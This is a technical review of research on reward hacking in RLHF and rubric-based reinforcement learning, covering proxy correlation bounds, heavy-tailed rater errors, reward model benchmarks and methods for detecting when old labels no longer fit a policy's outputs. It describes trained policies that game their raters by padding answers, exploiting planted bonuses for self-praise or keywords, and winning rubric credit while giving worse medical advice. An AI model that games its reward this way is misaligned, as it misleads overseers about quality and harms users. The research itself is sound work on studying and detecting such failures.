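*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines the correlation between the rater's score and true quality on the behavior of a reference policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the score in a way that leaves true quality lower than the reference policy's.

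One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The aim is short commutes, and the score is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimized for speed, the self-driving cars blocked the highway's on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The original correlation was real, but human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so the data from ordinary driving couldn't show what happens when cars do.

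Their main theorem says how much of the correlation's value survives optimization. If the correlation under the reference policy is r, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [reported gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The formula measures each gain in standard deviations under the reference policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is C − 1, with C calculated against the reference policy. The theorem assumes that the reference policy can produce any output the new policy can. It assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed, so it covers the rare flaw as well as random noise.

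The theorem's guarantee is cautious because it is so general. For best-of-n, the χ² divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With the first example's correlation of 0.8, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.44 for best-of-4, where the actual gain is 0.82. The guarantee stays positive up to best-of-21. For best-of-1,000, it allows a loss of 12.7 standard deviations, although the actual result is a gain of 2.59. A developer with a well-correlated rater can therefore justify a little selection from old labels alone, but not much. The developer also needs r for the reference policy's own outputs, which a holdout built from other models' outputs may not supply.

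The bound uses χ² divergence because KL divergence rises little when rare outputs become common. Raising the flaw in the second example from 0.1% to 10% of outputs gives a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats but a χ² divergence of 9.8. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model without any penalty, its quality, as scored by a larger reward model, fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With a KL penalty it rose to 16.81, and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. Both penalized results use the best strength for that penalty, which a developer can identify only by measuring true quality.

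### Errors with heavy tails

The first example is encouraging partly because normal distributions rarely produce extreme values. A rater's errors can instead have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the original policy and no gain in true quality.

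Suppose the rater's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. One output in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that draws 1% of its outputs from that group raises its average score by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original policy. Drawing one output in 10,000 from those with errors above 100,000 also raises the average by more than 10 points, and the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. If true quality is normally distributed, its average can barely have changed, because a divergence of K nats can shift it by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 0.07 here. A limit on KL divergence therefore can't prevent this kind of failure.

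Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for errors that have light tails and are independent of quality. In that case, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. This result generalizes the first example.

Independence between error and quality matters as much as the tails of their distributions. The paper describes a rater that is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from average quality. On the rest, the ordinary outputs, it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all of the most extreme scores belong to ordinary outputs, because large errors on them are far more common than extreme quality. As selection gets stronger, the average quality of the selected outputs tends to 1, not to 0 as the paper states, because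 selection also favors the top of the ordinary range. Quality still stops improving there.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for heavy tails, one built on a model with 1.4 billion parameters and one on a model with 7 billion. Both gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These reward models are small and old by current standards, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. LLM judges and rubric graders usually score on a bounded scale, which rules out heavy tails. A rare flaw can still be a problem on a bounded scale, because flawed outputs only need to score higher than the others. Kwa and colleagues suspect that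 dependence between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, explains the overoptimization that others have measured.

### How much optimization a fixed set of comparisons can support

The results so far take the rater as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement is possible when all knowledge of human preferences comes from M comparisons. In their model, every possible response has a true quality drawn independently from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. For a policy within K nats of the original, they prove that

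true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms come from separate arguments. The first is that the average of a normal distribution can be shifted by at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good the rater is. The second is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so its expected quality remains average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of about 2pM random draws, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

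Collecting more comparisons is therefore a slow way to allow further optimization. If p is 0.01, the data limit is 4.17σ for 300,000 comparisons and 4.69σ for three million, so ten times the labels raise the limit by 12%. With 10,000 comparisons and p at 0.001, the data term is the smaller one beyond about 3 nats, roughly the optimization pressure of best-of-56. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. The theorem caps the gain but does not predict a decline under further optimization. A developer also can't simply look up p, a stylized measure of how far preferences learned on one prompt apply to others.

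The experiments fit the predicted dependence on M well. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and recorded the best true gain that best-of-n achieved with each. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. That was only slightly better than log M, which explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels log M fitted that model slightly better. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the data can't separate the value of more labels from the value of more varied prompts.

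The proof depends on choosing the pairs without knowing the quality of the responses or which prompts will come up. Off-policy labels are collected under similar conditions, since people supply them before anyone knows what the optimized policy will write. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work adaptive collection, in which earlier results guide the choice of new pairs. In their model, adaptive collection alone would not help much, because each new response is another independent draw from the same distribution. Knowing the prompts would help more, since every comparison could then involve relevant responses.

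The model leaves out the stronger reason to expect more from fresh comparisons. Real outputs resemble one another, and an improved policy's outputs are better on average than the original policy's. Comparisons between the improved policy's outputs involve differences that the old labels rarely covered, including any flaw that selection has made common. In the second example, 2,000 pairs from the old policy contain about four flawed outputs, while 2,000 pairs from the best-of-1,000 policy contain about 2,500.

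## What experiments show about raters on outputs trained against them

A direct test of a rater would have people label a policy's outputs before and after the policy is trained against that rater, then measure how much the rater's agreement with people changed. The second round of labeling is expensive because every newly trained policy needs its own labels, so most researchers replace people with a stand-in judge, which is a stronger model or a panel of models. Those experiments show how far two automated raters diverge during training, which may differ from how far either one diverges from people.

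### People as the reference

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test with human raters in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, using an early version of their reward model and varying the strength of the KL penalty. People compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries, and the reward model predicted how often they would prefer the policy's. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with their choices.

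The same researchers also measured pairwise agreement on summaries from policies trained with human feedback. ROUGE, an older metric that counts words shared with a reference summary, matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs from supervised models but only about 50% of pairs from the trained policies. The learned reward models still matched people's preferences on about 62% of pairs from the trained policies. This is well short of reliable, though people may find these summaries harder to tell apart.

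In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's score on existing labels predicts the quality of the policy it helps train. They used nine reward models and one starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top choice became the preferred answer in a pair, and a randomly ranked answer became the rejected one. The researchers then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't score new outputs during training. The nine resulting policies differed only in which reward model had chosen the pairs.

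Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) cast 12,190 blind votes on answers from these nine policies and three unmodified Llama models. The starting policy scored 1178, and the table shows each trained policy's difference from that score. Every score has a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 10 points either way.

| Reward model used in training | Points above or below the starting policy |
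|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | +11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 |

The best policy's lead of 38 points over the starting policy means people would prefer its answers about 55% of the time. The bottom four reward models produced no detectable improvement, although the researchers had picked all nine from popular models that scored well on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Larger reward models were not reliably better either, since the largest came last and the InternLM2 model with 20 billion parameters finished 31 points behind the one with 7 billion.

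Frick and colleagues compared these results with scores on Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark they had built partly from 16,038 earlier Arena votes on answers by 20 other models. Scores on the benchmark correlated with the results at up to 0.77, and pairwise accuracy on the earlier votes was the best predictor. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 models, measured by Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient, had almost no predictive value. This finding supports the earlier caution about using rank correlations, such as AutoEval's, to choose a rater for training. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

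Off-policy human labels were useful in this case, but the result rests on only nine policies. With nine points, a correlation of 0.77 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also looked at many combinations of metric and prompt category, which tends to inflate the highest correlations. The benchmark's votes came from the same site as the final votes, so the prompts and voters matched better than a developer can usually expect. The negative correlation for RewardBench is just as uncertain, particularly because selecting high scorers left a narrow range of scores.

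DPO made the test fairly mild because each reward model scored only the starting policy's answers, never those of the policy trained on its choices. Frick and colleagues warn that methods which keep scoring new outputs may cause more overoptimization. The human votes rank the trained policies but don't measure how often each reward model agreed with people about those policies' answers.

Arena's image-model training in October 2026 has the same limitation, because a model can improve by less than its rater predicts and still overtake its rivals. Live votes put FLUX.2-dev in second place, which is better evidence of real improvement than a stand-in judge's score would be. Arena reports that the method also moved another image model, Ideogram 4, past every publicly listed open-source model.

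### Benchmark results as the reference

*RewardBench 2* covers many more reward models and judges the results mostly by tests with known answers. A reward model's main task in the benchmark is to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The researchers compared 113 reward models' benchmark scores with their usefulness in best-of-16 selection. One policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven test suites covering mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer that a reward model scored highest and graded it as the policy's answer.

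The correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. Scores on the factuality questions predicted the results best, and scores on the mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. The correlation is high partly because the reward models varied widely in quality, and it is easier to predict that a very poor one will select badly than to separate two good ones. Still, 113 reward models give a much more stable estimate than nine.

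The result was different when the researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples new outputs, scores them and limits the size of each update. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine test suites, and a comparable model trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but among those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5, a higher score barely improved the policy, and most of the policies performed about as well as the DPO model.

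Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this, often failing to improve the policy at all. They had been built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy was a Tulu model. Both models come from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but different teams fine-tuned them. Performance also fell when a reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the prompts used in PPO. The gap between model families remained when the researchers repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, and it did not show up in scores on other reward-model benchmarks either.

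Benchmark scores still tracked best-of-16 results for the reward models in the PPO experiment, so the reward models that gave disappointing results in training could still select well among the starting policy's answers. Best-of-16 only selects from those answers and shifts the output distribution by at most 1.84 nats, while PPO can shift it further. This is consistent with the reward models failing on outputs that appeared only during training, but the researchers did not measure agreement on those outputs, so the cause remains unknown. They also reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run, which hides any later decline.

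*RewardBench 2* recommends copying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy and prompts, which is less risky than downloading the highest-scoring model.

### Reward models as the reference

With a model as the reference, researchers can label as many outputs as they like and follow the whole course of optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with six billion parameters played the part of people. It labeled pairs of outputs, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers optimized policies against the smaller models while the large one scored the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true gain closely followed

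best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak. A developer who knew where the peak was would have some room for error, but finding it requires judgments from a source other than the rater.

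Larger reward models and those trained on more labels allowed larger gains. The study also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out data are equally robust to optimization, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. This is some of the better evidence for validating raters on held-out labels, but it comes from a setting with no human inconsistency, where the rater and its reference were the same kind of model.

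Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. Larger reward models were more robust.

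This check needs no new labels, but it catches only errors that the two reward models don't share. If neither half of the labeled data includes invented quotations, both reward models may overrate outputs that contain them, and their scores will rise together.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) examined reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models performed about equally well on held-out data, yet gave quite different scores to outputs from policies optimized against one of them. The held-out labels therefore did not determine how a model would score unfamiliar outputs. Combining several reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when their seeds had differed from pretraining onward, but did not eliminate it, because all the models shared some errors that averaging could not remove.

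### Rubric graders against a stronger panel

Much of the 2026 evidence concerns rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini, the inexpensive model that Gunjal and colleagues had used, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model. As a reference, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

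Before training, the researchers measured each grader's agreement with the panel's majority on the starting policy's answers to 1,000 prompts per subject. Every 25 training steps, they checked 300 test prompts and identified the criteria that the grader had begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these new credits, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
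|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected by the whole panel, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected by the whole panel, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 39% at the first checkpoint is compatible with the grader's 83% agreement with the panel because the two figures have different denominators. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If the panel considered 30% of the criteria met, GPT-4o-mini would credit 33.5% of them, and 31% of those credits would be wrong. A grader can therefore have high overall agreement and still give many false credits when the policy fails most criteria, and training rewards those credits.

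Part of the later rise may come from the measure, because a better policy has fewer criteria left to satisfy, so errors can make up more of the new credits even if the grader makes no more mistakes than before. Other results suggest the problem was real. The panel's scores for the policies trained against GPT-4o-mini leveled off while GPT-4o-mini's own scores for them kept rising. On HealthBench, which a different model graded using physicians' rubrics, the medical policy peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed near there. The rise in false credits was also about the same size for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against GPT-4o-mini. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure variation between training runs.

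The kinds of error hardly changed during training. In 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the graders usually accepted part of a compound requirement, credited something the answer didn't state, or accepted a loosely related statement in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Someone reading the starting policy's answers could therefore have seen which errors were likely in these runs, though not how common they would become.

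Medical and science experts also labeled about 3,200 criterion judgments in each subject, but on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers scored the graders against these labels by macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1. The two graders were ranked correctly by their scores on these off-policy human labels, but a developer could easily have thought a difference of four to six points too small to justify using the more expensive grader.

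The same labels weaken the case for treating the panel as a better reference than GPT-OSS-120B, because the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, practically the same as GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel unanimously rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B has credited, people might agree with either. The 15–21% of medical credits that the panel rejected may therefore include some that people would accept. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is more reliable because the experts also found that grader less accurate.

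Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a similar divergence in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. They used Sonnet only for these checks because it cost at least 20 times as much per token. On the harder part of HealthBench, Sonnet's score for the trained model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the trained model lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

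Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge can't make one score curve fall while the other rises. A changing bias could, for example if Claude Sonnet 4.6 dislikes formulaic writing more than people do and so lowers its score too much as the policy's writing becomes more formulaic. The researchers found formulaic shortcuts in the outputs and took them as evidence of real hacking, but only human readers could determine how much worse the answers had become.

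Their remedy is to omit a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. With about half the criteria omitted, the average score over steps 400–600 was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on HealthBench and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on ResearchQA. The peaks improved much less. Stopping the original runs at their peaks, 31.2% and 67.5%, would have given higher scores than these late averages, but no one could have told from GPT-4o-mini's score that the peaks had passed.

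### A rater with a known error

In the studies above, nobody knows exactly where the rater is wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding a known error to the rater. They scored each output with an ordinary LLM judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the output had a chosen feature, such as certain words, self-praise or a particular format. They used the judge's score without the bonus as the reference. That score has biases too, but the two scores differ only by the added error.

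As with the rare flaw discussed earlier, a holdout can't reveal the added error if the starting policy's outputs never contain the rewarded feature. The policy may still learn to produce that feature during training.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, at very different times. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for certain words after 116 steps, for format after 301 and for self-praise after 478. This order matched each feature's relationship to good answers early in training. The rewarded words appeared slightly more often in successful outputs, so ordinary improvement made them more common, whereas self-praise appeared more often in unsuccessful ones. In the other two settings, the policy did not exploit the bonus during the run, and the researchers suspect that the features were too rare for it to find in time.

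A rater's flaw doesn't always ruin the policy. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for certain words, the score still rose, to 44.4, but with the bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. A developer can't infer from one training run without problems that a rater is safe, because a flaw that didn't affect that run might affect a longer one.

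### Rubrics that leave something out

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something people care about. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the panel compare the medical policy before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the same models preferred the starting policy on 78.4% without it. They rated the trained policy's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

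The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to faults it should avoid, so a policy could raise its score by adding material. The instructions for judging without a rubric instead favored shorter answers, because judges had to count false claims and mark down long lists containing several errors. People without these instructions might have preferred the starting policy less often.

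*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger reversal after training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and evaluating it with two sets of HealthBench criteria. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria for each case, which resemble those in training. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which ask whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both sets, so a difference between judges can't explain the gap. Physicians wrote the criteria but didn't grade any answers.

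The trained policy's answers were four times as long. Given only the information that a baby had a fever, the policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Length alone didn't explain the result, because cutting the answers by 42% didn't change their score on the physicians' criteria. Grouping the original criteria so that an answer got credit only for meeting a whole group recovered about a third of the loss. The weighted sum had let the policy make up for a missed decision with easier points.

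The researchers saw this incentive before training, when they edited the starting model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them. Naming an additional item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. This kind of test needs no new human labels, but someone has to think of the right edit.

The damage varied by subject. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. For writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. For science, whether training appeared to succeed or fail depended on the judge, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in only 1.2% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90.3%.

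### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a diagnostic that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares what the policy writes when it can see the rubric with what it would write unaided. At each checkpoint, the policy receives the prompt and the rubric and writes ten answers. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

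gap = average of [ln π(y|x) − ln π(y|x, rubric)], per token, over answers y written with the rubric

Suppose the policy gives each token of such an answer a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it. The gap is then ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. A gap near zero means the policy would write much the same answers without the rubric, so it has learned the rubric's criteria. If the gap stops closing while the grader's score keeps rising, the policy is probably getting the extra reward in some other way.

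In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was always closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Across three sizes of policy trained against GPT-4o-mini in medicine, stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the grader's highest score. The method depends on the policy writing good answers when it sees the rubric. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored those answers well above anything the policy wrote unaided.

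High correlations are easier to get between two curves that both rise and level off, and each configuration was run only once. More seriously, the gap measures progress toward the rubric, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the gap kept closing until the end of medical training, yet the panel preferred the starting policy when it judged without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the gap as a signal for when to stop training, but it can't replace checking whether people like the answers.

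### Where a holdout misled and where it did not

Existing labels worked best for comparing raters under limited optimization. They predicted best-of-16 results across 113 reward models and, less certainly, the outcome of DPO training across nine. GPT-OSS-120B also scored higher than GPT-4o-mini on existing labels, and the ranking was the same after training. A developer choosing a rater should therefore still begin with a holdout, preferably of human choices between natural answers to the kind of prompts the developer uses.

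Holdouts did worse at predicting what happens when a policy keeps learning from the rater. The PPO failures in *RewardBench 2* occurred despite high benchmark scores, and the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues were not equally reliable even though they performed equally well on held-out data. The rubric experiments are less clear examples of a misleading holdout, because agreement of 76% or 83% was already a warning, at least to someone who knew that another grader reached 92%. Two graders are not enough to establish a safe threshold between those values, and the grader with 92% agreement still rewarded medical answers that the panel liked less.

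The severity of the rubric results also depends on the experimental settings. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and most of the policies had eight billion parameters or fewer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used no KL penalty in its main runs, and Yang and colleagues continued training for hundreds of steps after the peak. These conditions are useful for studying reward hacking but may exaggerate how much of it a careful developer would see. Large developers also train more capable policies for longer, which could make reward hacking worse, but these experiments don't test that.

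Hardly any of the studies measured the same rater's agreement with people both before and after optimization. Stiennon and colleagues came closest. They compared predicted and actual preferences at different levels of optimization and reported 62% agreement on trained policies' summaries. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes a before-and-after comparison, but with DeepSeek-V4-Pro standing in for physicians. Before training, a judge from the training grader's family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, that share rose to nearly half. This is a large loss of fidelity if DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges these answers as physicians would, which nobody checked.

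The votes that Frick and colleagues collected could supply some of the missing evidence. Each trained policy took part in about 2,000 comparisons. Scoring those answers with the reward model used to train the policy would show how often that model agrees with people, to within about two percentage points. The benchmark already includes the same model's agreement with people on older answers. The two sets of answer pairs would need to be matched for difficulty, because answers from closely related policies are harder to tell apart. The calculation would use the existing votes, the stored answers and the nine reward models.

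## Testing whether old labels still cover current outputs

As a policy trains, its outputs may change enough that a simulated rater's accuracy on held-out human labels no longer applies to them. Several checks can help show when this may have happened, without new human labels, by comparing current outputs with old ones. These checks detect changes in the outputs, not errors in the rater, so they can justify collecting fresh labels but can't replace them.

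The comparison should use old and current outputs that answer the same prompts. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) separates response shift, in which the same prompts get different answers, from prompt shift, in which the prompts change. Running the current policy on the holdout's prompts isolates response shift. If users have also started asking about new subjects, the developer has to compare the old and new prompts separately.

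### Checks that need no new labels

Training software usually records the KL divergence from the starting policy, so this check needs almost no extra work if the starting policy also generated the holdout's outputs. If other models generated them, the developer has to sample outputs from the current policy and average ln [π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]. This requires the old models' probabilities, which providers of closed models often don't disclose. When K models generated equal parts of the holdout, the divergence from the whole mixture is at most ln K above the divergence from the closest model, or about 3 nats for 20 models.

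KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Gao and colleagues found that quality peaks at a much higher divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, so a limit learned from one method doesn't carry over to the other. They also point out that drift unrelated to the reward can raise the divergence harmlessly, while a small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a policy's behavior. In an earlier example, a flaw's rise from 0.1% to 10% of outputs added only 0.37 nats. The measure is more useful within one method. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same divergence, so a developer who has found the peak in one run has some basis for predicting it in the next.

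With little extra work, a developer can also calculate what share of current outputs are longer than 99% of the holdout's. If that share is 30% rather than the expected 1%, the holdout contains almost no evidence about nearly a third of current outputs. The same method works for lists, tables, citations and refusals. Length deserves particular attention because many raters favor longer answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) combined an LLM judge's scores with the length of each answer, and accuracy in ranking pairs of models rose from 91.8% to 94.4%. However, this method misses changes in any feature the developer didn't think to measure.

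The rater's scores will also have shifted. Landesberg and Narayan measure how far the old and new score distributions overlap with the Bhattacharyya affinity:

affinity = ∫ √(p_old(s) × p_new(s)) ds

Identical score distributions have an affinity of 1, and distributions with no overlap have an affinity of 0. One standard treats values below 0.5 as a severe mismatch and requires at least 0.85 before old data is reweighted. For best-of-n, the affinity between scores on the same prompt is 2√n/(n + 1), which is 0.87 for best-of-3, 0.80 for best-of-4 and 0.47 for best-of-16. By this standard, even best-of-4 shifts the scores too far for reweighting. Pooling the scores from all prompts hides part of the shift, because differences between easy and hard prompts widen both distributions. Training is supposed to raise the score, so a shift doesn't show whether the outputs improved or the policy found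 something that the rater overrates.

A classifier can detect differences that nobody thought to count. The developer collects equal numbers of old and current outputs, trains a small model to tell them apart, and tests it on prompts it hasn't seen. Accuracy near 50% means it found no difference. The best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + D)/2, where D, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the old and current policies give to any set of outputs. If the best classifier were right 55% of the time, D would be 0.1, and the rater's agreement with people could differ by at most 19 points between old pairs and new ones. A real classifier may be much worse than the best one, so accuracy near 50% doesn't guarantee that the difference is within this limit.

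High accuracy can mislead as well. If a policy starts opening every answer with the same word, a classifier can identify its outputs perfectly, even though the rater may still judge them just as accurately. Accuracy can also stay low when a rare flaw spreads, since raising its frequency from 0.1% to 10% of outputs adds only five points to the best possible accuracy. The classifier is perhaps most useful for choosing which outputs to read, since those with the highest predicted probability of being new show the developer what has changed.

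The most expensive check uses several independently trained raters. The developer has them all judge the same old and current pairs, then compares how often two raters prefer the same output in each set. Lower agreement on the current pairs suggests that the labels used to train the raters don't determine how to score the new outputs, as with the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues that differed only in their random seeds. However, agreement may also fall just because the current pairs are closer in quality.

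Comparing different kinds of raters may reveal more about whether old labels still cover current outputs. Lin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with the implicit reward model that DPO produces, which scores an output by how much more probable DPO training has made it. On held-out data from the same source as the training data, the two were about equally accurate, with the ordinary model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the ordinary model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments.

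None of these checks can detect an error that every rater shares. KL divergence or a classifier may detect that the outputs have changed, but neither of them, nor the self-internalization gap, compares the outputs with human judgment. Agreement among raters can even rise as the error spreads. In the earlier example, best-of-1,000 selection raised the share of flawed outputs from 0.1% to 63%. Suppose two raters each match people on 80% of ordinary pairs, with independent errors, and both always prefer a flawed output to an unflawed one, while people always prefer the unflawed one. The raters agree with each other on 68% of old pairs. After selection, 46% of pairs contain exactly one flawed output. The raters agree on all of those and on 68% of the rest, so their overall agreement rises to 83%, while each rater's agreement with people falls from 80% to 43%.

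Gao and colleagues say that experiments that use one reward model to check another may not transfer to real settings, partly because reward models are substantially correlated with each other.

### Reweighting the old labels

If the outputs have shifted, the developer can try to correct the holdout's estimate by counting some old pairs more heavily, namely those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. This method is called importance weighting. The weight of a single output is

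w(x, y) = π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)

and the rater's agreement with people on current pairs is

A(new) = E[w(x, y) × w(x, y′) × a(x, y, y′)], with y and y′ drawn from the old policy

The two weights multiply because the outputs are independent draws. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the same weight for retraining a reward model on old labels. People's preference between two outputs doesn't depend on which policy generated them, so it cancels out of the ratio. In practice, the estimated agreement rate is the total weight of the pairs on which the rater and the human agree, divided by the total weight of all pairs. If they agree on pairs with weights of 3 and 1 but disagree on a pair with a weight of 4, the estimate is 4/8, or 50%, compared with 67% for an unweighted average.

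The method requires that the old policy could have produced every output the current policy produces. If the old policy gives an output zero probability, that output never appears in the holdout, and no weight can make up for its absence. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models formally meet this requirement because they give every possible text some probability. In practice, though, an output with a probability of one in a trillion won't appear in any holdout that people could label, and common sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, which makes many probabilities exactly zero. The prompts and human raters must also be comparable to those behind the holdout.

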